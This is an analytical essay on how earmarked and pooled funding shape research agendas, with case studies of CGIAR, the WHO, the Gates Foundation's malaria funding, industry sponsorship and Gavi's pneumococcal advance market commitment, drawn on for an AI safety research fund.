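The Fund revived gap-filling in a limited form. Each programme had an approved budget for Windows 1 and 2 combined. Managers first spent the Window 2 money that donors had assigned to the programme, then topped up the budget from Window 1. The livestock and fish programme, for instance, drew only 4% of its combined budget from Window 1 because donors had already assigned it nearly all the rest through Window 2. In principle, this left more core money for programmes that donors had overlooked.

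The rule weakened partly because centres that had worked hard to attract Window 2 donors complained that each success cost them Window 1 money. Some of those donors agreed, since they had expected their contributions to add to a programme's income, not replace other donors' money. Most programmes were also below their approved budgets, which gave managers room to loosen the link between the two windows.

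The larger problem was that the Fund never had enough to fill the gaps. From 2011 to 2014, the research programmes received 65% of what the council had approved for them from Windows 1 and 2. They received 103% of the planned amount from Window 3 and bilateral grants, which donors make directly to a centre. The amounts varied widely around these averages, as these figures from Wadsworth show.

| Programme | Received from Windows 1 and 2, as share of budget | Received from Window 3 and bilateral grants, as share of budget |
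|---|---|---|
| Gene banks | 101% | 161% |
| Wheat | 100% | 38% |
| Livestock and fish | 90% | 54% |
| Policy and markets | 51% | 152% |
| Rice | 45% | 143% |
| Dryland cereals | 44% | 66% |
| All programmes | 65% | 103% |

Wheat received its full share of common money from the first two windows but little from project donors. Rice received less than half its share of common money but far more from projects than it had planned. Managers may have been filling gaps by holding back common money from programmes that were well funded from other sources. It is equally possible that the rice scientists sought projects because the Fund had left them short. Wadsworth considered both explanations and could not tell which was right.

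The programme for dryland cereals, such as sorghum and millet, had the smallest total budget in the portfolio and received 54% of it. Neither the council nor individual donors made up the rest, although a pool that existed to fill gaps ought to have funded this programme first.

The approved budgets were a poor guide to need. The council considered the programmes one at a time, over about 18 months, and so never compared them. Wadsworth thought the budgets reflected what each lead centre had received in the past more than the likely value of its future research. If so, even perfect gap-filling would have brought every programme up to a target based on old priorities. A pool can therefore entrench existing topics even if its donors earmark nothing.

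The common part of the Fund was also the least stable. Between 2016 and 2017, CGIAR's total funding fell by 6%, but the money in Windows 1 and 2 fell by 24%, while bilateral grants rose slightly. According to MOPAN's *Organisational Performance Brief* (2020), centres had planned around unrealistic expectations of the Fund and then had to divert effort to raising money elsewhere. This would have given scientists good reason to choose a three-year project for a single donor over a ten-year breeding programme.

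### Attempts to win back core money

About a third of CGIAR's money now comes through Windows 1 and 2, and donors have earmarked more than half of that. CGIAR (2024) expected donors to restrict 57% of new contributions to its common channel in 2024. In its budget for 2025, CGIAR (2024) expected them to restrict 54%, leaving $133 million unrestricted. The planned figure for research programmes in 2026 was 52%. The restricted share appears to be falling slowly, but the channels are also shrinking. CGIAR budgeted $260 million of new money for its programmes in 2025 and planned to pass them $177 million in 2026.

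The 2025 budget also shows how core money can follow old priorities even when no donor interferes. CGIAR was starting a new six-year portfolio that year and had not finished comparing the merits of the new programmes. It therefore allocated the money by matching each existing project to the new programme it most resembled, and promised that each centre would continue its existing work. CGIAR planned to revise the allocations later in the year. Continuity is valuable in plant breeding, where a new variety can take a decade, but this method does not help topics that were missing from the previous portfolio.

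CGIAR now limits the narrowest earmarks. A donor that wants to give $4 million to one of the 50 "areas of work" must give at least another $4 million either to Window 1, which is core funding, or to a whole programme. Donors can meet this requirement entirely through programme funding, so the rule may not bring in any core money. Gene banks are exempt, so donors may restrict their entire contribution to them.

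Donors can also qualify for a vote with less money if they leave it unrestricted. A funder qualifies for a voting seat on the System Council by giving a weighted average of $10 million a year. CGIAR counts each Window 1 dollar three times, each Window 2 dollar twice, and each dollar for Window 3 or a bilateral project once. A seat therefore costs about $3.3 million a year in core money, $5 million in money for a named programme, or $10 million in project grants.

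In April 2025 CGIAR set up a working group, which Mendes co-chaired, to find stronger incentives. Its first report listed some demanding options, including requiring every voting member to give a minimum share of its money through Window 1 and reconsidering whether project money should count toward a seat at all. The final report in November 2025 recommended neither. Mendes proposed keeping the weights and raising the thresholds gradually until 2030. The group also wanted to let new donors qualify with pledges of any kind, whereas before, a pledge could get a new donor a temporary seat only if the money was for Windows 1 and 2. Under the proposal, a government could earmark everything it gives and still vote on how to spend other members' core money.

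The working group was bolder about overheads. CGIAR takes 2% of each contribution for central services. That doesn't cover their cost, and Window 1 money has made up part of the difference, so donors of core money subsidise the administration of other donors' projects. The World Bank's member urged the group to deal with this free-rider problem. The final report recommended a new charge on Windows 1 and 2 and new Window 3 projects from 2027, and on bilateral projects from 2028. Removing the penalty on core money may do more to attract it than selling seats, since most large donors already have a seat.

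When the System Council met in December 2025, CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025) called funding "an important structural constraint". Switzerland committed $15.5 million for 2025 at the meeting, and Norway promised 264 million kroner for the three years from 2026. The council also approved a two-year budget for 2026–27, although CGIAR will still review its funding projections and allocations annually.

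The most ambitious recent proposal comes from the Food Security Leadership Council and Australia's Crawford Fund, which both support agricultural research. In *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research*, their leaders, Fowler and Coffey (2026), ask each donor to give at least 75% of its regular CGIAR contribution as general support. They argue that donors follow passing fashions and let the basic functions of research institutes decay. They also want CGIAR to return to raising farm productivity without harming the environment. It now has eight science programmes, another for spreading innovations, three "accelerators" and five areas of intended impact, which they consider no basis for setting priorities.

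Fowler and Coffey are in effect asking for two changes, and one would not necessarily bring about the other. CGIAR's own governing bodies adopted the long list of goals, and more core money would let them pursue the whole list. The 75% could also go to a single centre. A donor that gave general support only to the rice institute would still be choosing to fund rice research, even though the institute's scientists could choose their own projects.

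### How much earmarking explains

CGIAR's topics changed most before its donors did much earmarking. According to Alston and colleagues, productivity research fell from 70% of spending in 1972–76 to 40% in 1982–86, a period when about three-quarters of the money was unrestricted. Its share then fell only to 34% by 2002–05, while earmarking spread. Between the first two periods, spending on productivity research still rose from about $107 million to $164 million a year because total spending grew so fast. But CGIAR chose to spend much of that growth on other topics, even though most of its money was unrestricted.

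Alston and colleagues report that, like CGIAR, public research institutes in rich countries came to spend a smaller share of their budgets on farm productivity, probably for much the same reasons. These institutes are the closest thing to a comparison group, though a loose one because they serve different farmers. If they made the same shift without depending on CGIAR's pool, changing opinion in donor countries may have caused both shifts, and earmarks may have been only one of the ways it influenced researchers.

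Earmarked money for forest policy may not have come at the expense of plant breeding, though critics tend to assume it did. The World Bank's evaluators leaned toward the critics' view but conceded that donors might never have given the same money for breeding. An environment ministry that pays for a forestry project, for example, may have no authority to pay for wheat research. In that case, refusing the earmark would leave CGIAR with a smaller budget and the same amount of wheat research.

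To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need centres that faced the same donors and the same environmental problems but kept their core funding. Nobody has found such a group. A change of topic would not be enough to show agenda capture, since some of the new topics had good evidence behind them. The record supports the narrower claim that donors who could choose between common and restricted channels moved toward the restricted ones, in the 1990s and again after 2011, and that the centres spent more time raising money as a result.

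### Returns on the research, and the case of the gene banks

The shift away from productivity matters because crop research has paid off so well. Alston and colleagues gathered published estimates of the returns to CGIAR's work and converted them to a common measure, the value today of all future benefits per dollar of cost. The median was about 10 to 1. As a check, they added up the benefits of nine especially successful sets of crop improvements, credited only a quarter of the total to CGIAR, and compared that with CGIAR's entire cost from 1960 to 2010. The ratio was still 7.5 to 1, even without counting any benefits from CGIAR's other research.

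Pooling may not be the reason for the high returns, however. Developing countries' own research institutes, each of which answers to a single government, also had a median return of about 10 to 1, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Crop research in developing countries seems to have high returns whoever pays for it. The two kinds of institute also worked together on many varieties, so their results are hard to separate.

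These figures also don't prove that the newer topics were a mistake. Researchers have often measured the benefits of plant breeding but rarely those of policy or environmental research, partly because it is easier to count bags of grain than to trace the effect of a better forestry law. The limited evidence gives some reason to doubt the benefits of the newer topics. A 2018 review of nine studies of farming practices meant to conserve soil and water found that adoption was consistently lower than CGIAR's impact assessors had expected. Alston and colleagues add that, in their experience, research bodies commission such evaluations more to defend their budgets than to set priorities. Their own study received money from the SoAR Foundation, which campaigns for agricultural research.

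Gene banks are the best candidate for work that pooled funding has protected. Breeders everywhere can use their collections, including breeders in countries that pay nothing. A gene bank has to operate every year and rarely produces a result that a donor can announce. In 2003 the World Bank's evaluators found that a lack of money was harming the collections, then about 600,000 samples, as core funding declined.

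The gene banks did much better under the new Fund. Between 2011 and 2014, they received all of the funding approved for them from Windows 1 and 2, while the average programme received about two-thirds. These two windows supplied 80% of the gene banks' income, compared with 41% for the research programmes as a whole. Project donors gave the gene banks more than CGIAR had planned for, but still only $17 million over four years.

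This doesn't prove that the collections would have decayed without a pool. Wadsworth's figures combine Window 1 with Window 2, where donors can name the programme they support, so some of the money may have come from donors who cared about gene banks in particular. The Crop Trust, which exists to finance crop collections, shares a seat on CGIAR's council. It is also unclear how much the joint decision contributed, since a single large donor could set aside a fixed budget for gene banks, as CGIAR now does.

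## Agenda capture and how to show it

When a research body's topics drift toward its donors' interests, the donors may have taken over its agenda. But the body may also have learned something new, or the donors may have persuaded it. To show agenda capture, a critic has to establish four things:

1. The donor wanted something different from what the body's own process had chosen.
2. The body's total spending then moved toward what the donor wanted.
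3. No new need or new evidence explains the move.
4. The body could not realistically have refused the money.

The best evidence of what a body wanted is a strategy or budget that predates the gift. Even this can mislead, because staff who know what a large donor likes may write it into the strategy before anyone asks, so that the body and the donor seem to have agreed all along. Any measure of the body's spending has to cover money from every source, because the body can offset an earmark by moving its core money elsewhere. Whether it could have refused the gift depends on how much of its budget the donor supplies, who else would pay, and how many of its staff would lose their jobs.

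Donors can also control an organization without earmarking anything. Sridhar and Woods (2013), in *Trojan Multilateralism*, describe how the United States won changes across the whole World Bank by threatening to withhold money from the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. That fund historically made up only about a quarter of the Bank's lending. In the late 1970s, for example, the Bank promised not to lend to Vietnam to save a round of contributions. Staffing may be another channel. Thorvaldsdottir, in *Earmarking, Staffing and Control of International Organizations*, found that donors earmark less strictly when more of their nationals work at a UN agency. A low share of earmarked funding may therefore mean only that donors have other ways to get what they want.

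Donors are entitled to ask whether a body spent their money well, and to withdraw if it didn't. They can use audits and published results to hold it to the work it agreed to do. Capture is different because it changes which work the body does. The two are hard to separate when donors insist on measurable results. Vaccine doses are easier to count than improvements in how clinics are run, so a body that has to report numbers every year may gradually stop trying to improve clinics.

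A donor has persuaded a body, rather than captured it, if the body would keep its new priority after the donor left. This is hard to check while the donor is still paying, and harder if the donor also funds the research meant to settle the question.

### The World Health Organization's two budgets

Sridhar and Woods compare earmarked gifts to the Trojan horse. The money looks multilateral because an international body spends it, but it brings one government's aims into that body. They analyse this with principal-agent theory, which studies how someone who delegates a task keeps control over whoever carries it out. Donors can do this by offering the international body stronger incentives, reducing its information advantage, or monitoring it more closely.

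They found that earmarks clearly gave donors the first of these powers at the World Health Organization (WHO), but that its staff kept much of their independence. Staff still know more than any single government does, and the director-general appoints the WHO's expert advisory panels. The countries of each region elect the director of their regional office, and the six offices make many of their own decisions, so even the full membership has trouble supervising them.

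Governments pay the WHO compulsory dues, and the World Health Assembly, where each country has one vote, decides how to spend them. Governments, foundations and other donors also make voluntary contributions, usually for purposes they choose. Voluntary contributions grew from 48.8% of the budget in 1998–99 to 77.3% in 2008–09. The percentages that Sridhar and Woods report for 2008–09 imply the following amounts.

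| Use | Core money | Voluntary money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $240 million (25%) | $1,960 million (60%) | $2,200 million (52%) |
| Non-communicable diseases | $77 million (8%) | $127 million (3.9%) | $204 million (4.8%) |
| Injuries | $45 million (4.7%) | $111 million (3.4%) | $156 million (3.7%) |
| Everything else | $598 million (62.3%) | $1,068 million (32.7%) | $1,666 million (39.4%) |

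Donors to the WHO wanted something different from what the Assembly had chosen. The WHO spent about $3 on infectious diseases for every $1 on non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease in its core budget, and about $15 for every $1 in its voluntary budget. It also could not have refused the voluntary money, which was three-quarters of its income, without closing most of its programmes.

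Need may explain the difference. HIV had spread widely, and SARS and avian influenza had alarmed governments. The Assembly had voted in 1988 to eradicate polio, so donors who earmarked money for polio were paying for a goal that the members had set. However, the polio campaign depends heavily on the Gates Foundation, which supplied about 35% of its budget in 2020, according to *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems' resilience*.

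Sridhar and Woods say that the WHO's core budget roughly matched the global burden of disease. That seems generous, since non-communicable diseases caused more of the world's ill health than infectious diseases did, and the core budget still favored infectious diseases, though less than the voluntary budget did. Joint decisions left the same gap at the World Bank, where, by their figures, just 2% of core health spending in 2005 went to non-communicable diseases, a smaller share than the WHO's donors gave them.

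The Bank's figures are also weaker evidence of donor control than they look. Its trust funds for health grew from $95 million in 2003–04 to $2.4 billion in 2006–07, nearly as much as its core health funding. But the Bank's largest trust fund was the Global Fund, which received 35% of trust fund contributions in 2008. The Bank only holds that money, so some of the growth may have had little to do with its own agenda.

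Sridhar (2012), in *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?*, extends the argument to science and concludes that funders' priorities largely determine which diseases researchers study. Her figures come from the same WHO and World Bank budgets, which mostly pay for things other than research. They show which diseases donors favoured, but not whether any scientist changed research topics.

The WHO has been trying to get more flexible money since then. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023) found in *Flexibly funding WHO?* that voluntary contributions kept growing between 2010 and 2021. In 2020 a separate foundation was set up to raise money for the agency from companies and wealthy individuals. Its founders promised to pass the money on "as flexibly and predictably as possible", according to *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*. In 2022 the Assembly agreed to raise compulsory dues in steps, aiming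 for them to equal half of the agency's 2022–23 base budget by 2030–31. Higher dues deal with the problem more directly, because a new donor who gives flexibly at first can start earmarking later.

### The malaria "cartel"

The best-known accusation of capture in medical research concerns a single donor, the Gates Foundation. In 2007 Arata Kochi, who led the WHO's malaria programme, complained in a memo to the director-general that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their research funding was linked. The New York Times obtained the memo. According to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, Kochi argued that it was becoming hard to get an independent view of the science because the scientists had an interest in protecting each other's work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation*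 (2008) reports that he also feared the foundation could take over the WHO's role in making policy.

The foundation rejected the accusation. Tachi Yamada, who ran its global health programme, told the newspaper that the foundation encouraged outside review and did not hold the scientists it supported captive.

The Gates Foundation had the means to influence malaria research. It had spent about $1.2 billion on it since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) compares this with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s.

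After Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, the foundation also changed what it wanted from researchers. It put much more emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease but would not protect the vaccinated person. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria* adds that researchers were also looking for a pill that would both cure malaria and block its spread. The form of malaria common in Asia and South America, which can hide in the body and cause repeated fevers, also received more attention. Kochi thought donors should spend more on mosquito nets and accused the foundation of pressing scientists to follow its approach, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008).

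These topics became more important because of a new goal, not a new discovery about malaria. Even so, Kochi's priorities weren't necessarily those of the WHO, whose director-general, Margaret Chan, had publicly backed eradication. And if the recurring form of malaria had received too little research, the Gates Foundation was steering scientists toward a neglected problem. That would fit the foundation's *Strategy Overview Malaria* (2011), which describes its focus as problems that do great harm to poor people but get too little attention and funding.

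#### The WHO's refusal to be hurried

One of Kochi's examples lets us check whether the WHO could say no. A consortium funded by the Gates Foundation was testing whether giving infants a full dose of an antimalarial drug at routine vaccination visits would protect them from malaria. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* describes how the WHO handled the treatment. In October 2006, a group of technical experts reviewed 11 studies and recommended it, with close monitoring. A second committee agreed in December.

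The WHO then cancelled the final review, planned for May 2007, because newly available trial results included severe adverse reactions not reported in earlier trials. The technical experts met again in October and called the treatment promising, but withdrew their recommendation and suggested another review in 2008. Some of the researchers thought the WHO was delaying needlessly.

The foundation asked a committee of the US Institute of Medicine to look at the question, and the committee concluded that the treatment reduced bouts of malaria by 20–30%, according to *Development of behaviour change communication strategy for a vaccination-linked malaria control tool*. The WHO finally recommended the treatment in 2010. *Evaluation of health system readiness and coverage of intermittent preventive treatment* reports that by 2021 only Sierra Leone had adopted it on a large scale, even though seven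 trials had shown a benefit without severe adverse reactions.

The WHO had therefore resisted well-funded researchers for about three years, which is strong evidence against the claim that the foundation had captured its malaria policy. If the researchers were right, the delay may also have led to infant deaths. Kochi left his post in 2008, but a WHO spokesman quoted by Global Policy Forum said Kochi was on leave for reasons unrelated to his comments.

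The scientists were in a weaker position than the WHO, since few other donors could have replaced the foundation's grants. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, analysed 1,094 of the foundation's grants from 1998 to 2007, worth $8.95 billion, and found that 20 organisations received 65% of the money. They also concluded that the foundation awarded grants through informal networks without independent peer review. People from six of its malaria programmes disputed this in a reply, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They added that most of their programmes' money was passed on to developing countries even where the main recipient was a European or American institution. The foundation paid for their work, so the reply can't settle whether they were free to disagree with the foundation.

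### Studies across many organisations

Political scientists led by Bernhard Reinsberg and Mirko Heinzel have tried to measure the effects of earmarking more generally, but they have mostly studied how well organisations perform rather than what they work on.

Their main source is the Earmarked Funding Dataset, which Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya (2024) introduced in *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations*. It covers 342,812 earmarked aid activities from nearly 50 donors and more than 340 organisations between 1990 and 2020. They combined it with MOPAN's ratings of 32 organisations and compared how funding changed after good and bad ratings. Organisations that achieved better results later received more earmarked funding, while core funding did not vary with performance. This suggests that at least some earmarking rewards good work. The dataset records what donors paid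 for, but not what the organisations would have chosen to do with the same money.

#### Performance and cost

Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, used 64 MOPAN assessments of 32 organisations from 2009 to 2021. They separated process performance (such as planning, staffing and learning from mistakes) from outcome performance (useful and lasting results). A 30-percentage-point rise in the earmarked share of funding was associated with a fall in process performance of more than a third of a standard deviation, but with no detectable change in outcome performance.

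One reason is paperwork. In 2016 the WHO wrote 2,301 interim reports and 699 final reports for individual donors, or about eight a day.

The causal claim is less secure than the correlation, because badly run organisations may attract earmarks when donors don't trust them with core money. To address this, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya used competition from organisations in similar sectors to predict how much earmarked money each one would accept. The negative effect remained in most versions of this analysis but was not statistically significant once they included all their control variables, and the regressions had only 46 observations. They also say in their policy advice that earmarks support less relevant and less sustainable work, but they found no effect on the outcome measure that includes relevance and sustainability.

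In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) studied a much larger sample of 7,571 individual projects from the World Bank and four other development bodies. They argue that donors delegate to such bodies for their expertise but then weaken it by demanding control. On a scale from 1 to 6, World Bank evaluators rated the Bank's own work about 0.07 points lower on earmarked projects. The Bank also spent about 1.5 times as much supervising them.

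The difference in ratings is very small, and it disappeared when Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg looked at whether projects achieved their objectives. Among the other four bodies, only the African Development Bank showed a statistically significant effect. The cost difference is larger and more convincing, though a second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, produced the implausible estimate that earmarked projects cost about 20 times as much to supervise.

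Economic growth is a less subjective measure of results. *Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid* (Heinzel and Reinsberg, 2024) compared squares of land 50 kilometres wide with and without World Bank projects between 1995 and 2014. Core-funded projects raised local economic output by 3% to 10.3%, and earmarked ones by 1.6% to 5.5%. Reinsberg (2025) found that earmarks vary in their effects, so these averages may not apply to a light earmark for a broad theme. The supervision costs are probably the most relevant result for a research fund, because scientists who write reports for ten donors have less time for science, whatever their topic.

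#### Topics

The study closest to the question of capture is Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria's *Issue congruence in international organizations* (2024). It compares World Bank spending with the priorities of officials, citizens and others in the countries the Bank serves, using 269 surveys from 114 countries between 2012 and 2022. They argue that spending matches these priorities better where recipients have a formal way to take part in decisions, and worse where donors restrict how their money is spent.

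A poor match would be evidence that recipients want something else, but it could arise without capture, because the Bank's own staff and board might disagree with recipients even if every dollar were core money. To show capture, researchers would need to compare spending with what the Bank's internal process had chosen before the earmarks arrived. For a safety research fund, they would compare spending with a ranking of topics that its scientific panel completed before it saw any donor's conditions.

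The early leaders in earmarking aid were small countries with generous aid budgets, which also makes it harder to see earmarking as powerful states taking over international bodies. The Netherlands, Norway and Sweden supplied more than half of all earmarked aid from 1990 to 2001, according to Eichenauer and Reinsberg. France, Germany and Japan hardly used earmarks in the late 1990s.

### Companies as funders

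Companies have a more obvious reason than governments to prefer some research questions over others. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, many of them from medicine. In the 19 that compared bodies of research, industry favoured questions about products and activities it could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed firms promoting lines of research that supported their legal and policy positions. In the other ten, researchers described their own experience, and most knew that sponsorship could affect what they studied.

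Comparisons of published research can't show whether a sponsor influenced scientists or chose ones who were already interested in its products. Internal documents are stronger evidence because they record what the sponsor wanted beforehand.

*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 National Caries Program* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) is based on such documents. The American institute was planning a large programme against tooth decay. The sugar industry could not deny that sugar caused decay, so it promoted research on a vaccine and on enzymes that break up plaque, which would let people go on eating sugar. It built relationships with the institute's leaders, consulted members of its expert panel and sent in a report on research priorities. The institute copied or adapted 78% of that report in its first call for proposals,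 and left out research that could have hurt the industry.

The institute had public money and could have ignored the industry, so this wasn't strictly capture by a donor. But its agenda moved as it might have if the industry had been paying. Rules against earmarking would not have prevented this, since the influence came through advisers and a well-prepared document. A pooled fund that accepts no conditions from companies can still end up with their priorities if it relies on their experts to write its calls for proposals.

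For AI, the best evidence concerns what companies study themselves. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. The research involving companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and included less work on other methods, the ethical and social effects of AI, and uses such as health care. These differences could reflect whom companies hire and what equipment they own as much as any wish to steer the field.

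It also doesn't show what happens when a company funds outside safety researchers, as AI companies do through the Alignment Project. Grants may not be the main source of influence. A researcher who needs a company's permission to study its most capable model will find it hard to refuse the company's terms, whoever pays their salary.

### What earmarks can add

Donors may give less if rules prevent them from earmarking their money. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg found that core aid to international development bodies stayed roughly stable from 1990 to 2020, while earmarked aid grew from almost nothing to about half of the total. They conclude that earmarked aid mainly added to core funding instead of replacing it. This evidence is only suggestive, because donors might have given more core funding if they had been unable to earmark. At CGIAR, some donors do seem to have moved money out of the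 common pool.

Donors to the WHO gave non-communicable diseases a smaller share of their voluntary money than the World Health Assembly gave them of the core budget, but $50 million more in total. Suppose the WHO had refused all voluntary contributions and the Assembly had kept giving these diseases 8% of the core budget. Spending on them would have risen only if donors had turned at least 49% of their voluntary money into core contributions. If donors had converted a quarter of it and kept the rest, spending on these diseases would have fallen from $204 million to about $142 million, even as their share of the budget rose.

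An earmark can also protect a pool's joint agenda when the most powerful member wants to stop the work. In the early 1990s the United States withheld much of its contribution to the World Bank to press for reforms. Heinzel and Reinsberg describe how other donors covered the missing money through an earmarked trust fund and protected projects that the Bank had already planned.

Michael Green and Matthew Bishop, who wrote a book praising large-scale philanthropy, make a broader defence of donors who act alone. Critics had complained that the Gates Foundation was not accountable to the WHO or to developing countries. In *Questions Raised About Gates Foundation's Health Grants*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Green and Bishop's reply, "That may be the point". They argued that the lack of accountability left the foundation free to take risks that others would not agree to. A donor with an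 unusual view may be the only one willing to pay for a topic that most members of a pool consider hopeless. That donor would also be free to overfund a popular topic, so the value of an earmark depends on whether the topic was short of funds beforehand.

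## Gavi, the Global Fund and CEPI

A health fund can influence research by paying to develop a product (push funding) or by promising to buy it once it exists (pull funding). A push funder has to choose projects before anyone knows which will work, and applicants usually know more about their chances than the funder does. A pull funder pays only for success and lets developers choose the method, but it has to describe the product in advance, and developers have to believe that the money will still be there when they finish. CEPI relies mainly on push funding and Gavi on pull funding. The Global Fund buys products that already exist, so it affects research mostly by showing developers which diseases they can sell products for.

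### The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why companies invest too little in vaccines for poor countries. The buyers have little money and press for a lower price as soon as a vaccine exists. By then the company has already paid for its research and factory, so it will accept almost any price above the cost of making another dose. Companies expect this and invest less, or nothing. Under an advance market commitment (AMC), donors promise beforehand to top up the price of any vaccine that meets a published specification. In return, the company agrees to keep its own price close to the cost of production.

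In 2007, six donors pledged $1.5 billion to try the idea. About three-quarters came from Italy and Britain, and the rest from Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation. They chose vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The WHO estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year.

Gavi set a target of 200 million doses a year. A company that committed to supplying a share of that target for ten years received the same share of the $1.5 billion. Gavi and the receiving country together paid the company at most $3.50 for each dose, and the company's share of the $1.5 billion added another $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses.

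In March 2010, for example, the drug company GSK agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, which earned it $225 million of the subsidy. GSK would receive $7 a dose for about the first 64 million doses and $3.50 for the other 236 million. At those prices the contract was worth $1.275 billion, 18% of it from the subsidy.

Tying the subsidy to promised capacity kept a company with a small factory from collecting all of it. If donors had simply added $3.50 to every dose, a single supplier could eventually have claimed the whole fund, and building a larger factory would only have let it do so sooner.

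Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists every contract up to 2020, which add up as follows.

| Company | Years of contracts | Doses promised per year | Subsidy | Price per dose after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 2010, 2011, 2013, 2018 | 93 million | $697.5 million | $3.50, falling to $2.90 |
| GSK | 2010, 2011, 2013 | 72 million | $540 million | $3.50, falling to $3.05 |
| Serum Institute of India | 2020 | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |
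| Not awarded | | 25 million | $187.5 million | |

Two companies that already had vaccines in late trials when the donors made their pledge received 82.5% of the money. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that donors moved the fund's remaining money to COVID-19 two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract.

### Research or production?

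The AMC's first stated objective was to speed up the development of suitable vaccines. Its designers considered six diseases. Three of them, malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, would have tested whether a promise to buy can draw companies into difficult early research. They chose pneumococcus because they wanted a quick test of whether the promise could expand supply. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and two that covered the strains common in poor countries were close to approval.

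Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation that the AMC's secretariat commissioned, found that the commitment had very little influence on research because both late-stage vaccines would have reached the market anyway. GSK had already invested in a factory, and the earlier version of Pfizer's vaccine had sales of nearly $2 billion by 2006. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reached the same conclusion in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), arguing that children in poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price and that research had never been the obstacle.

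The commitment might still have encouraged companies whose vaccines were at an earlier stage. About 14 companies had pneumococcal programmes by 2015, nine of them in early trials or still in the laboratory. Boston Consulting Group could not attribute any of the nine to the AMC, though experts it interviewed thought some companies might have continued their programmes because of it. Only one company, Panacea Biotec of India, said the announcement had led it to give its vaccine higher priority, and by 2015 that vaccine had completed only phase 1 trials.

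In 2006 forecasters expected a third supplier by 2015 or 2016, but the Serum Institute's vaccine didn't qualify until 2019. Serum had begun work on it before the AMC, with money and technical help from the Gates Foundation, so push funding deserves at least some of the credit. Gavi's final evaluation, which drew on interviews with 71 experts, also found no evidence that the AMC had sped up the development of new vaccines. It did find that the AMC had shown manufacturers how valuable the market in poorer countries was. A Gavi (2020) press release had said that the mechanism had "now achieved everything it set out to do", which is hard to reconcile with either evaluation.

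The AMC did change some research at the two established companies, by leading them to adapt a finished vaccine for customers they would otherwise have served badly. In rich countries they sold the vaccine mostly in single-dose syringes, which take up a lot of refrigerated space. For Gavi they supplied it in vials, which need up to two-thirds less storage. Both later developed a four-dose vial with a preservative, which required new formulations and clinical studies.

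The case that the AMC expanded production and use is stronger. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the two vaccines differ in other ways, and by March 2015 Gavi had spent $1.18 billion of its ordinary funds on the pneumococcal vaccine, compared with $851 million from the AMC. Kremer, Levin and Snyder also helped design the AMC, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

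#### The cost of waiting for a newcomer

Donors wanted more supply immediately, but they also wanted a third company to enter later and bring down the price. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, therefore held back part of the expected demand in each of the first four rounds of contracts. GSK and Pfizer told the evaluators that they couldn't justify building factories for doses that nobody had ordered. Holding back demand, together with technical problems in production, led to shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. The shortages delayed the vaccine in an estimated 23 countries, and up to 26 million children were born without access to it.

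Any fund that reserves money for undeveloped alternatives faces a similar drawback. It may be worth accepting, since Serum eventually offered a price 31% below the lowest previous one. In this case, though, the reserve delayed protection for years and did little to speed up the newcomer.

MSF thinks Gavi overpaid because its negotiators knew too little about the companies' costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that setting the price too low would have been a much worse mistake, since a company that refused to take part would have left children without a vaccine. In one of their calculations, $3.50 is the better offer if a price of $2 carries even a 4% risk of refusal. That result depends heavily on how else donors would have used the savings. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less.

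#### Why donors choose products that are nearly finished

Kremer and colleagues think that an advance market commitment for a more distant goal might do more good, but that politics favours closer ones. A company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for it, while scientists with an early idea have less to gain and fewer resources. A politician who backs a distant goal will probably have left office before it pays off, if it ever does. Closer goals can win out even when every donor sincerely wants innovation. Kremer and colleagues propose launching several smaller commitments together, some for quick successes and others for ambitious goals, or having teams design rival commitments and compete for the money.

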